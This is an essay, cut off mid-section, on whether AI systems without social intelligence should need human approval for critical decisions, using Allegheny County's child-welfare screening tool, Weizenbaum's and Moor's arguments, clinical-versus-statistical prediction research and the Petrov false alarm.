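# Should AI systems that lack social intelligence be kept under human-in-the-loop control for critical decisions?

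## The question and the terms it uses

Under human-in-the-loop control, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that it is commonly recommended for automated systems in fields from healthcare to business. The recommendation matters most where artificial intelligence (AI) influences grave decisions about people, such as a diagnosis, a prison term or the removal of a child from a home. One old argument for this control is that AI systems learn from records, which do not teach them to understand people, so someone who does understand people should have to approve each such decision.

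### A decision in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, the child protection office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. The tool informs the first of several decisions that can end with a child leaving home, which is whether to investigate a concern reported by someone such as a teacher, relative or neighbor. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. For other reports, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator or close the matter. The intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

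According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the model uses county records on everyone named in the report: the child, other children in the household, the parents and the alleged perpetrator. The records cover earlier contacts with child protection, the courts and the jail, and include the child's birth certificate. The model does not use race as a predictor. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, list the variables in the second version of the model. They started with 451 and kept 126 after using a regression method that discards weak predictors. These include the mother's age when she gave birth, the months a parent spent in the county jail over the past year, the number of reports about the child in the past 90 days, and whether the latest report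 came in before noon. Separate yes-or-no variables record the type of allegation, such as neglect or a caregiver's substance abuse.

The developers fitted this version to reports from 2010 to 2014 that the county had investigated. The model predicts whether a court will order the child out of the home within two years. It returns a score from 1 to 20, with 20 the highest predicted risk, and each score covers five percent of the cases. In the developers' test data, about 55 percent of the reports that scored 20 ended in a placement within two years. The screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household.

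A score of 20 is therefore a forecast of what a court will do, not a finding that a parent has hurt a child. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may predict how institutions respond and miss the underlying danger, so they compared the scores with hospital records. The county's current public page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. The score also doesn't determine whether a child is removed from the home. The investigator who visits the home never sees it, and a judge must order the removal.

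A critical decision is one that can gravely affect a person's life, liberty, health or livelihood and is hard to reverse. Removing a child plainly qualifies. Less obviously, so does the choice to investigate, because a report that the county wrongly closes can leave a child in danger, and a later correction does not undo an injury. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued to companies in 2020, uses similar criteria. It ranks decisions by the severity and probability of harm and lists reversibility as a further factor. On that scale, an online shop's product recommendations need no human check, since the customer still decides whether to buy. The definition used here leaves out probability, so a decision remains critical even where mistakes are rare.

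Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people's beliefs, feelings, intentions and norms, and to act well on that understanding. One part of it is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and knowledge to others and predict what they will do. Suppose a screener takes a third call in a month from an estranged father in a custody dispute. She needs theory of mind to work out whether he believes his daughter is in danger, wants material for a hearing, or both. Getting him to describe what he saw without making him defensive draws on the rest of social intelligence. Calls about the same issue keep coming in such disputes, which is partly why the developers of the county's first model dropped the half that predicted repeat reports. A high score could reflect a custody dispute.

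### Where the person stands

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller reads sensors, sends instructions to a machine and then reads the sensors again. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that decisions about people have no such feedback, and that the metaphor obscures what the person does. This objection is fair, and the way to address it is to ask what the person can do in each arrangement, and when.

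With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts. Allegheny County handles neglect reports this way. The model returns a score, and the screening staff must decide before an investigator sets out or a file is closed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person to a gate. The county's 2019 rules influenced that decision a little by making an investigation the default when the score was above 17 and the report included a child of 16 or younger. A supervisor who wanted to close such a report had to justify it in writing. About a quarter of all reports fell under that rule. Closing one of these reports is an override, meaning that a person replaces the system's recommendation with a different decision. A supervisor who lets the default stand is still in the loop, because a compulsory sign-off is a gate on Baum and Laux's account, however routine it becomes.

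A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. Suppose the county let the software dispatch an investigator to every family above the cutoff and gave the supervisor an hour to cancel. Baum and Laux call a person in this role a switch. The supervisor's screen might show the same score and the same two buttons as before, but not responding now has the opposite effect. If she spends that hour on the phone to someone else, the investigator goes.

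A human over the loop sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its results in aggregate. In the county, this would be a manager who chooses the cutoff, keeps race out of the inputs, and reads a quarterly table of how many families the software sent investigators to and what the investigators found. Nobody would look at a particular family's file before the visit. The manager could change only how the software treats later reports.

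Sources use these terms differently. PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. Baum and Laux count periodic review and setting limits in advance as forms of "on the loop", though they note that neither can change the decision at hand. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adds "human in command" for people who keep ultimate authority over a system, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a prediction, which describes a human in the loop. So the oversight a policy document provides may well differ from the kind it names.

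One person can also hold more than one place. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a radiologist who overrides a diagnostic system's output for one patient and also reports its pattern of errors to the people who oversee the whole system. The places belong to roles, and an organization can fill several at once. Allegheny has a supervisor at the gate for each neglect report and managers who revise the cutoffs. In 2019, the low-risk rule, which recommends closing a report, covered scores up to 10 and children no younger than 12. By 2024, it covered scores up to 12 and children as young as seven.

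### Scores, advice and actions

The Allegheny model is a predictive scoring system, and much of the writing on human oversight is about such systems. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a prediction from a recommendation, a decision and its execution, and a score is only a prediction. The person who receives the score has a fairly narrow job. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, describes it as deciding whether the output makes sense given wider context that the person has and the tool lacks. Few people would claim that a weighted sum of jail months and birth records reflects any understanding of an estranged father's motives, so the dispute over scoring systems is mainly about whether the decision needs that understanding and whether the screener adds it.

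A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. If the screener gave one a transcript of the father's call and asked for advice, she would get several paragraphs, perhaps including a reading of his motives and a reasoned recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such text often has no single correct answer to check it against, and that the reader must also catch hallucinations, which are fabricated statements presented as fact. The policing paper adds that the system now does the analysis the person used to do, so it is less clear what independent view the person brings to the review. Language models also change the basic argument, because their output at least resembles social intelligence. This raises the question of whether they have any, which hardly arises for a system that only produces a score.

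An agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that carries out many steps toward a goal by using tools such as databases and email. An agent in the county's office might read the report, request school records, write to the mother and book the visit. The difficulty is deciding when a person should review its work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists points at which a person can be involved, from setting the goal and approving the plan to confirming a single transaction or investigating afterwards. The person sees different information at each point. Someone who approves the plan cannot catch a wrong address in the ninth step, while someone who must approve every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent writes to the mother before asking the supervisor, the supervisor has only been notified and has no control, since nobody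 can unsend the letter.

### The argument in four premises

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum is the best-known early author of the argument for keeping a person in the loop, and it still appears in much the same form. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that AI often lacks an understanding of human values and experiences, and conclude that in medicine and criminal justice it should support professional judgment and not replace it. The county says nearly the same of its screening tool. With the steps written out, the argument has four premises:

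1. AI systems learn from recorded data and lack social intelligence.
2. Critical decisions need social intelligence.
3. A person in the loop supplies it.
4. What the person adds outweighs the delay, the cost and the new errors that human review brings.

The conclusion is that no critical decision by an AI system should take effect until a person has made or approved it.

The first two premises establish only that something is missing, not that a supervisor with a screen and a queue will provide it. The third premise makes that further claim. It requires both that human beings in general have social intelligence and that this reviewer has the relevant information, time to think about it, and the willingness to act on it. It also needs a reason for putting the person *in* the loop, since someone on the loop may have the same abilities and get in the way less often. The first premise is about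 systems at a particular date, so it can become outdated. In the second, the word "need" is ambiguous. It can mean that decisions turn out worse without social intelligence, which one can measure, or that a decision about a person is defective without it even when the outcome is good.

The terms augmentation and synergy help to test the third premise on its measurable reading. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI does better than either does alone. Suppose that out of 100 reports, a screener alone decides 70 correctly, the model alone 80, and the two together 75, which is augmentation without synergy. A county that had relied on screeners alone would make more correct decisions after adding the model, but one that already let the model decide would make fewer after adding a screener. So where the model alone is more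 accurate than the person alone, an argument from accuracy for putting a person in the loop requires synergy.

The "new errors" in the fourth premise include automation bias and deskilling. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A screener with this bias would investigate a family because of a high score, even though the file in front of her showed why the score was misleading. Deskilling is the loss of a human ability that people have left to a machine. It happens more slowly, and it also threatens the third premise, because a screener who has relied on scores for ten years may no longer have the judgment she is there to contribute.

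Each opposing view disputes a different premise. People who would judge a machine by its record dispute the second, because they think a system's lack of social intelligence does not matter if its decisions turn out better. Those who think current language models have some social intelligence dispute the first, and those who believe that a human in the loop gives false assurance dispute the third. A last group holds that people have a right to a human decision however accurate the system is, a position that has some basis in the European Union's rules on oversight. This group accepts the conclusion but denies that it depends on the fourth premise, since such a right would still hold if the disadvantages of honoring it outweighed the benefits.

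## The case that machines trained on data cannot judge human affairs

Weizenbaum came to the argument through ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s that held typed conversations in English. In its best-known role, DOCTOR, it answered a user's remarks with the kind of question a psychotherapist might ask. People confided in it even though it was fairly short and Weizenbaum explained in print how it worked. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, some of his colleagues asked for privacy while they told it their secrets, and psychiatrists suggested using such programs with patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum explained why he thought this was a mistake and extended the objection from psychiatrists to judges.

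### Weizenbaum's argument

Weizenbaum's book separates deciding from choosing. Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computation that somebody can eventually program. Choosing comes from judgment, which draws on things that can't be expressed as numbers, such as emotions. In Weizenbaum's sense, Allegheny County's software is deciding when it compares a score with a cutoff, while a supervisor is choosing when they ask whether a family should have to go through an investigation, given what the caller seems to want.

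Weizenbaum thought that judgment depends on knowledge a computer cannot acquire. Some of it comes from having a human body. Knowing how to comfort someone by touch is partly a bodily skill, and acquiring it takes a hand, "to say the very least". He held that any description of that skill in symbols loses something that matters for some human purposes. Other knowledge comes only from having been treated as a human being by other human beings. A screener whom adults didn't believe when she was a child may recognize why a caller keeps stopping mid-sentence.

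In Weizenbaum (1976), *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that this intelligence must still remain alien to a certain range of human affairs, because a computer learns about the world by a different route from a person. On this view, a system could reason better than every psychiatrist and still misread a patient's silence. How well current language models do on tests of social intelligence is a separate question, and those tests did not exist when he wrote.

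In the best-known passage, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of them may be correct. But he objected that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). He compared the computer to a very sophisticated coin flip. If a court convicts a guilty defendant by tossing a coin, the defendant still has a legitimate complaint, because nothing about the case affected the verdict.

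The comparison is strained, since a statistical score does depend on facts about the case. Weizenbaum raised a more plausible objection in a 1972 article, which Berry also quotes. He worried that no human would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says", leaving no basis for challenging it. That objection is strongest for a system whose workings nobody can explain.

### Cannot know, or ought not decide

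Weizenbaum claimed both that machines cannot know what these decisions require and that they ought not make them even if they could. In the fuller version of the passage, in Berry (2024), *Judging Computation*, he runs the two claims together. He first says that the limits on using computers are ultimately matters of "oughts", which is the moral claim. He then argues that because nobody *now* has a way to make computers wise, nobody should *now* give them tasks that demand wisdom. That reason depends on the technology of 1976 and would lapse if someone built a wise machine, a change that "always and necessarily" does not allow for.

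Weizenbaum made the moral claim most clearly when he wrote to McCarthy about therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in exchange. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as objects, and that this view of human beings would do too much harm to the wider culture. A trial in which the patients recovered would therefore not have satisfied him. Evidence could still bear on the claim, because researchers could investigate whether patients do come to see themselves that way. Front Porch Republic cites a 2022 study in which 55 percent of the sample preferred "AI-based therapy", but the popularity of machine therapy would not settle the claim either way, because Weizenbaum's point was about what people should accept.

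Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, put the argument into three steps: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be described in any language; so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, questioned the first step because people are sometimes better off when others treat them as anonymous, as in voting. Allegheny County's decision to keep race out of its model rests on a similar idea, that officials should ignore some facts about a person. Buchanan also warned that, pushed far enough, the argument implies that the worst human decision maker is better than the best program. The philosopher James Moor later replied that a computer's competence at a given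 kind of decision should be determined by testing.

Weizenbaum wanted computers kept away from these tasks altogether, so his argument does not lead directly to human-in-the-loop control. If a psychiatrist approves a diagnosis because a computer produced it, the diagnosis still rests on the grounds Weizenbaum rejected. Buchanan found a condition in the book that fits human review better. A competent manager must understand the basis for the program's decisions and remain able and willing to override them. Under that condition, a screener who sees only a score is poorly placed to supply what Weizenbaum thought was missing.

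### What a dataset leaves out

The modern version of the argument needs no theory of bodies or wisdom. It starts from how a statistical prediction works. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out the simplest case. Sort past cases into groups with identical recorded features, which one can call *x*. In each group, count how often the outcome occurred. The forecast for a new person with features *x* is then

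rate for *x* = (cases in the group where the outcome occurred) ÷ (all cases in the group).

Practical models usually fit a formula instead of counting group by group, but they too turn past frequencies into a forecast about one person.

Two people with the same recorded features therefore get the same forecast, however much they differ otherwise. If nothing about the caller enters the model, a family gets the same score whether an estranged father or a frightened grandmother reports it. A better dataset can capture more of these differences. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, so far more is machine-readable than in the 1950s. A transcript of the father's call could also go into the file. But somebody has to notice a fact before anyone can record it. A clinician may have to watch a patient's face and write down what it shows, so the process still starts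 with human judgment. Parents also have good reason to hide things from an office that can start the process of removing their child.

The recorded outcome is also often a substitute for the one that matters. Developers who want to predict crime usually have records of arrests. If the police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and a model fitted to those arrests gives the district's residents higher scores. Developers who want to find the sickest patients may use the cost of past care, which is low for a sick woman who cannot get to a doctor. Allegheny's model has the same weakness because it forecasts removal by a court. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. A different measurement would help, and for illness this is often feasible because a hospital can use test results instead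 of bills. It is harder for crime, since no record identifies the people who offended and were never caught.

A forecast from past rates also depends on the future resembling the past. Recht writes that populations change faster than organizations update their prediction rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within a few years. Retraining helps, but only after outcomes are known. To learn whether a court removed a child within two years of a report, developers must wait two years, so even a model they refitted every month would lack complete outcomes for the most recent reports. A screener, however, may hear this week that the town's only shelter has closed. She has an advantage only when she learns of a change before it appears in the data. Recht observes that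 the clinician is as stuck as the statistician if new cases are completely unlike anything before.

Predictions about rare cases are less reliable because there are few similar cases to learn from. Suppose the true rate in a group is 30 percent. An estimate from 1,000 cases will typically miss by about 1.4 percentage points, and an estimate from ten cases by about 14. Groups also shrink quickly as more features are used to define them. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible combinations, nearly one for each resident of Allegheny County, and the county's model has far more than twenty variables. A fitted formula gets around this by assuming, for example, that each factor adds a fixed amount to the risk regardless of the others. That assumption may work well for common combinations but be little more than a guess for an unusual one.

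Recording more about each person addresses the omitted facts but makes each person's combination of facts rarer, and Recht lists both too few features and too many among the ways such predictions fail. Pooling records from many counties gives larger groups but mixes places where the same record may mean different things. A language model's training text covers far more than one county's files, so the model may have useful information about a situation that the county has never recorded.

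### The broken leg

Recht retells the standard example of an omitted fact, which comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows about the leg correctly lowers the probability to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90 percent.

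The observer doesn't need to have seen a professor with a broken leg before, because she knows how legs work and what getting to a movie theater involves. Adding a column for broken legs would fix this one case. But a snowstorm, a death in the family or a fire at the theater would have the same effect, and nobody can list every such fact in advance. This is the strongest argument for a person who can look beyond the file, though it is about general knowledge and has little to do with social intelligence. For a social version, suppose that Glotz has just learned that his former wife will be at the theater with her new husband. Whether he goes now depends on how he feels about it, and the observer has to know something about him, or about people, to guess. A language model today could use either fact, but only if someone typed it in.

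Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice what a formula misses, but he did not conclude that observers should overrule tables whenever they see something unusual. He insisted on counting how often such exceptions turn out to be right. In an invented example covering 1,010 Fridays, Glotz stays home on the ten when he has a broken leg and goes on 900 of the other 1,000. Predicting every week that he will go produces 110 errors. An observer who changes the prediction only for the broken legs makes 100. If she also predicts that he will stay home on 50 ordinary Fridays because he looked tired or had a cough, and he goes on 45 of them, her total rises to 140. At these rates, her exceptions reduce errors only if more than about 44 percent of them involve something as certain to keep him home as a broken leg.

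So the example shows that a person can sometimes beat a good table, but not how often screeners can tell a broken leg from a cough. Recht also objects to the scoring method itself. In an average, each case is one among many, but the person involved cares about their own case, and a family doctor or trial judge may weigh benefits that the score leaves out.

### What Stanislav Petrov's decision shows

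The incident people cite most often for the value of human perspective took place shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren went off because a computer had classified a signal as an American missile launch, and within minutes it reported five launches. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The sun, clouds and satellite could line up this way near the equinox.

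Petrov gave more than one account of his reasons. In WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he recalls feeling that the people across the ocean were like him and probably did not want war. This account makes him an example of human perspective. In an Associated Press interview, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said instead that he had no time to think about whether he would start a world war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. Soviet ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. Podvig adds that the satellite's visual picture did not confirm one either, that the system was new, and that the officers knew it produced false alarms.

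Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have attacked with far more than five missiles. This is theory of mind applied to American commanders, but a programmer could have written it as a rule if anyone had thought of it beforehand. Engineers could address the physical fault too. Forden and colleagues report that the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the missile fields from a second angle, and that operators later built up a database of natural phenomena to help design future systems. Petrov still deserves credit for putting these reasons together within minutes, for a fault the designers had not foreseen, and for questioning the instrument as well as its reading.

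Petrov was not the only barrier to war, however. Podvig believes the alarm had already gone up the whole chain of command automatically. A launch would have required further orders from the leadership, and Soviet procedure was to withhold the final order until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig considers a catastrophe that night extremely unlikely, whatever Petrov had reported.

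The incident is weaker still as evidence that people judge better than machines. It is famous because Petrov correctly judged the computer's warning to be false. Podvig describes other errors that people caught. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on alert to about thirty command centers, and all but one recognized it as a mistake. In 1978 a commander ran a radar computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and headquarters called off the resulting warning of a Chinese attack about seven minutes before the supposed impact. These cases make Petrov look less exceptional, but they don't show that people can tell real alarms from false ones. No real nuclear attack has ever come, so an officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would also have been right every time.

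### Risk, relationship and context

Recent defenders of human judgment put less weight on missing facts. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum describe judgment as drawing on social and historical context, imagination and empathy as well as reasoning. They fear that people will come to treat the "correct" result of a calculation as the right thing to do. Fuller records could supply some of the context, such as a family's history with the agency, but they would not address this effect on the people who rely on the calculation, and might even worsen it by making the result easier to trust.

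DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, argues that high-stakes decisions combine facts with questions about what people owe one another. In an emergency room with too few staff after a highway pileup, for example, physicians keep revising their choices as patients worsen and new ones arrive. DeVita thinks this mixture of facts and values is too complex to compute. That is a claim about what machines can do, so testing could overturn it. DeVita concedes that false statements and unexplained reasoning in today's systems may be temporary problems.

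A harder problem comes up in DeVita's discussion of kidney transplants. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg have proposed giving a system ethical rules, surveying people about which features of a patient matter, and correcting the answers for bias. DeVita replies that a survey records what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. People can also agree that both health and time on the waiting list matter but disagree about which should count for more. No amount of medical data settles that. A physician who decides without a computer faces the same disagreement, so it doesn't make her more accurate than the software. But whoever sets the software's weights has already made part of the moral decision.

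DeVita also holds that people learn morality through relationships, which a machine cannot have. Relationships also have a practical use in child protection, where a mother may tell a caseworker she has known for three years something she would never put on a form. Yet people also told their secrets to ELIZA, which had no relationship with them, so willingness to confide does not depend on being understood. A machine might therefore obtain some of what the mother discloses, but if the advantage lies in the caseworker's having come to care about her, a larger dataset cannot replace it.

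Data cannot supply risk either. Weizenbaum asked what it could mean to speak of risk or courage in a machine, and Petrov, in WGBH's account, had accepted that he might go to prison. Unlike a program, a person has to live with her mistakes, which gives her a reason to be careful but also a reason to protect herself. A screener who fears being blamed for a child's death can send an investigator to every family on her list, including those she believes have done nothing wrong.

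## The case for judging the machine by its record

A screener who protects herself and a formula that omits facts can both make bad decisions, and one way to choose between them is to compare their results. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, made the fullest early version of this reply to Weizenbaum in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He asked what computers can do competently before asking what people should let them do.

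### Competence as an empirical matter

Moor counted the steps that lead up to a choice as part of making a decision. A coin flip involves no such steps, but Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and adjusted its scoring as it played more games, until it beat a champion. Moor saw no reason to deny that the program made decisions just because people had handed it the task. A president also makes decisions using power that other people have granted.

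Moor thought people should gather evidence to find out how well a computer makes a given kind of decision. For most kinds, nobody in 1979 knew whether computers would ever match people, and he criticized both optimists and skeptics for claiming to know. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written in 1958 that machines would handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future", while Hubert Dreyfus had argued that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. A program called DENDRAL was an expert at working out the structure of certain families of molecules but at best a novice in most of the rest of chemistry, so a good result on one task was little evidence of how a program would do on another.

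What counts as evidence depends on the decision. Under what Moor calls clear standards, every decision is plainly correct or incorrect. If a bettor keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions are hard to classify, and the fuzzier the standard, the more the justifications matter. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can read his reasons for particular ones.

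Moor's example of a program that offered justifications was MYCIN, which recommended drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules, each stating conditions and what followed from them. It could show a physician how it had reached its advice, so the physician could check a single recommendation without knowing the program's overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 percent of its recommendations acceptable. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of a physician's own choices the same experts would have accepted.

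Moor also answered Weizenbaum's claim that computers decide on bases no human being should accept. He said "bases" could mean the computer's internal workings or the reasons it can give. In his view, the workings need only produce good decisions reliably. A computer might also one day give good reasons, supporting a verdict with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. That might never happen, but Weizenbaum had not shown it to be impossible.

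Weizenbaum had also compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture. Moor answered that Weizenbaum was confusing a lack of information, which someone can supply, with a lack of competence. A physician from abroad may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at choosing drugs for one.

This works better for infections than for an estranged father's motives. It assumes that somebody can put the missing information into words, and Weizenbaum denied that this was possible for much of what people learn by having bodies and living among others. Moor could reply that if such knowledge matters, programs without it should make worse decisions, and a test would reveal that. But when the standards are fuzzy, the test relies partly on an expert's opinion of the program's reasons. MYCIN's explanations listed the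 rules it had applied, whereas a language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Good reasons are therefore weaker evidence of competence than they were in 1979.

Moor wrote that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer at the task in question. A company might announce that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff when the machine has only listed the 20 percent of staff with the least seniority.

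### Three dubious maxims

Even if a computer is competent, it might be wrong to let it decide. Moor therefore considered three general rules for keeping decisions from computers. He called them "dubious maxims" and gave a counterexample to each.

One rule would let people keep any decision they want to make. Moor agreed that it would be a pointless intrusion for a computer to choose which shoe someone puts on first. But people might also want to keep making medical decisions that a computer could make far better. Moor thought there was a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide if that would save many lives and prevent much suffering.

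Another rule would leave to people any decision they make more competently than computers. Against this, Moor imagined factory work or long space flights so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers than to make people endure them. His example has limited force for critical decisions about others, such as a screener's choice of which homes to investigate, because the mistakes harm someone other than the person spared the work.

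The last rule, that computers should never make decisions people cannot override, is the closest to human-in-the-loop control. Moor asked readers to imagine that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year, that computers drive with far fewer deaths and injuries, and that the accident rate soars when people override them. He argued that it would then be better to make overriding practically impossible. The argument doesn't depend on the crash records driverless cars now have, because one possible exception is enough to refute a rule about what computers should never do.

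Applying the example to an actual system would require comparing similar moments with and without an override. A high accident rate after overrides would not prove that the overrides caused the crashes, because people may grab the wheel mainly when a crash is already likely. Even if overrides do harm on average, some recognizable kind may help, such as stopping when a police officer waves, and designers could permit that kind and block the rest.

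All three counterexamples apply the same test of whether a computer or a person would better serve people's goals in the situation. The test covers more than accuracy, so if patients of machine therapists did come to regard themselves as objects, as Weizenbaum feared, Moor could count that against using the machines. But he could not accept that a human must decide regardless of the consequences.

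### The limit Moor kept

The only decisions Moor would never give to a computer were what our basic goals and values should be and which of them should take priority. His examples of these goals and values were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth and understanding. People judge everything else by these standards, so they have no further standard for checking whether a computer has chosen them well. Moor thought computers could still make a wide range of decisions, because people rarely change their basic values.

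He also left responsibility with people, since nobody can sue a computer. He said they must keep asking how a computer has shown its competence and why it is better than a person for the job. He worried that economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

Deborah Johnson, a scholar of computer ethics at the University of Virginia, objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that Moor's limit on values is impossible to keep, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision making. Allegheny County's screening tool can illustrate the objection. Nobody assigned the model to decide whether protecting a child matters more than leaving a family alone, but any cutoff for a default investigation ranks those two concerns. If the county lowers the cutoff, it will probably reach more children in danger and also intrude on more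 families that pose none. Moor's limit explicitly covers priorities among values, so he can't dismiss the cutoff as a technical detail.

He could answer that managers chose the cutoff and the software merely applied it. That defense is sound for a value choice that people can see and change, but much weaker for a language model whose advice treats a missed medical appointment as more serious than a mother's lack of a car. Nobody set that priority, and it may become noticeable only over many cases, so a supervisor who reviews one file at a time would struggle to notice it. Moor's limit is therefore a stronger reason for people to be over the loop than for them to approve each decision.

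### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists had been running the kind of test Moor wanted for decades. Meehl's 1954 book compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the information and forms a judgment. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure does the combining, often a weighted sum:

prediction = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

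Each *x* is a recorded fact, such as the number of earlier arrests, and each *w* is the weight given to that fact, which is the same in every case. Meehl found about 20 studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as success in training or return to crime. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinical ones or more accurate.

A later and larger review, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), covered 136 studies. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64, about equal to clinicians in another 64, and worse in eight. Those eight had no obvious subject or profession in common, but the clinicians had often received more information than the formula. This fits Moor's distinction, since the formula may have lacked facts rather than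 the ability to use them.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports the full meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians' on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In a large share of the studies the two methods performed about equally well, which still favors the formula where a professional's time is expensive.

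Experience did not remove the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. We would expect social intelligence to help most in an interview, so this result counts against the claim that decisions turn out worse without it. Interviewers can still be useful, because the mechanical method, as Grove and Meehl define it, can include their ratings as inputs. A screener could listen to the father, rate how credible he sounds, and let the formula combine her rating with everything else. Her social intelligence would then inform the prediction without giving her the final say.

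One reason simple rules do so well is that people weigh the same facts differently from day to day. A screener may give a parent's old drug conviction more weight on Monday than on Thursday, perhaps because of the case she handled just before. Suppose her judgments match the formula's on average but vary around it for reasons unrelated to the family. Then

her mean squared error = the formula's mean squared error + the variance of her day-to-day variation

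The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. A person who has no bias and uses the right weights on average will still have a mean squared error 25 percent higher than a formula's if her variation is typically half as large as the formula's error. A formula that copied her average weights would therefore do better than she does.

People also see too many exceptions, so they depart from the rule for minor reasons as well as good ones. They could learn to be more selective if they heard how their exceptions turned out, but they often don't hear. A child welfare screener who closes a report despite a high risk score may never find out whether the child was safe.

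Neither explanation requires the formula to be intelligent. The weighted sums in these studies had no understanding of people, yet they usually predicted human behavior at least as well as trained people who had it. This research is strong evidence against the premise that critical decisions need social intelligence, if that means forecasts about people are less accurate without it.

### The 2026 hurricane season

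In hurricane forecasting, the machine has the better record on one important measure, but people still make the decision. During a storm, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast every six hours. Afterwards, anyone can measure the track error, the distance between where the forecast put the storm's center and where it went. The NHC began using AI models in June 2025. One of them, from Google DeepMind, learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics.

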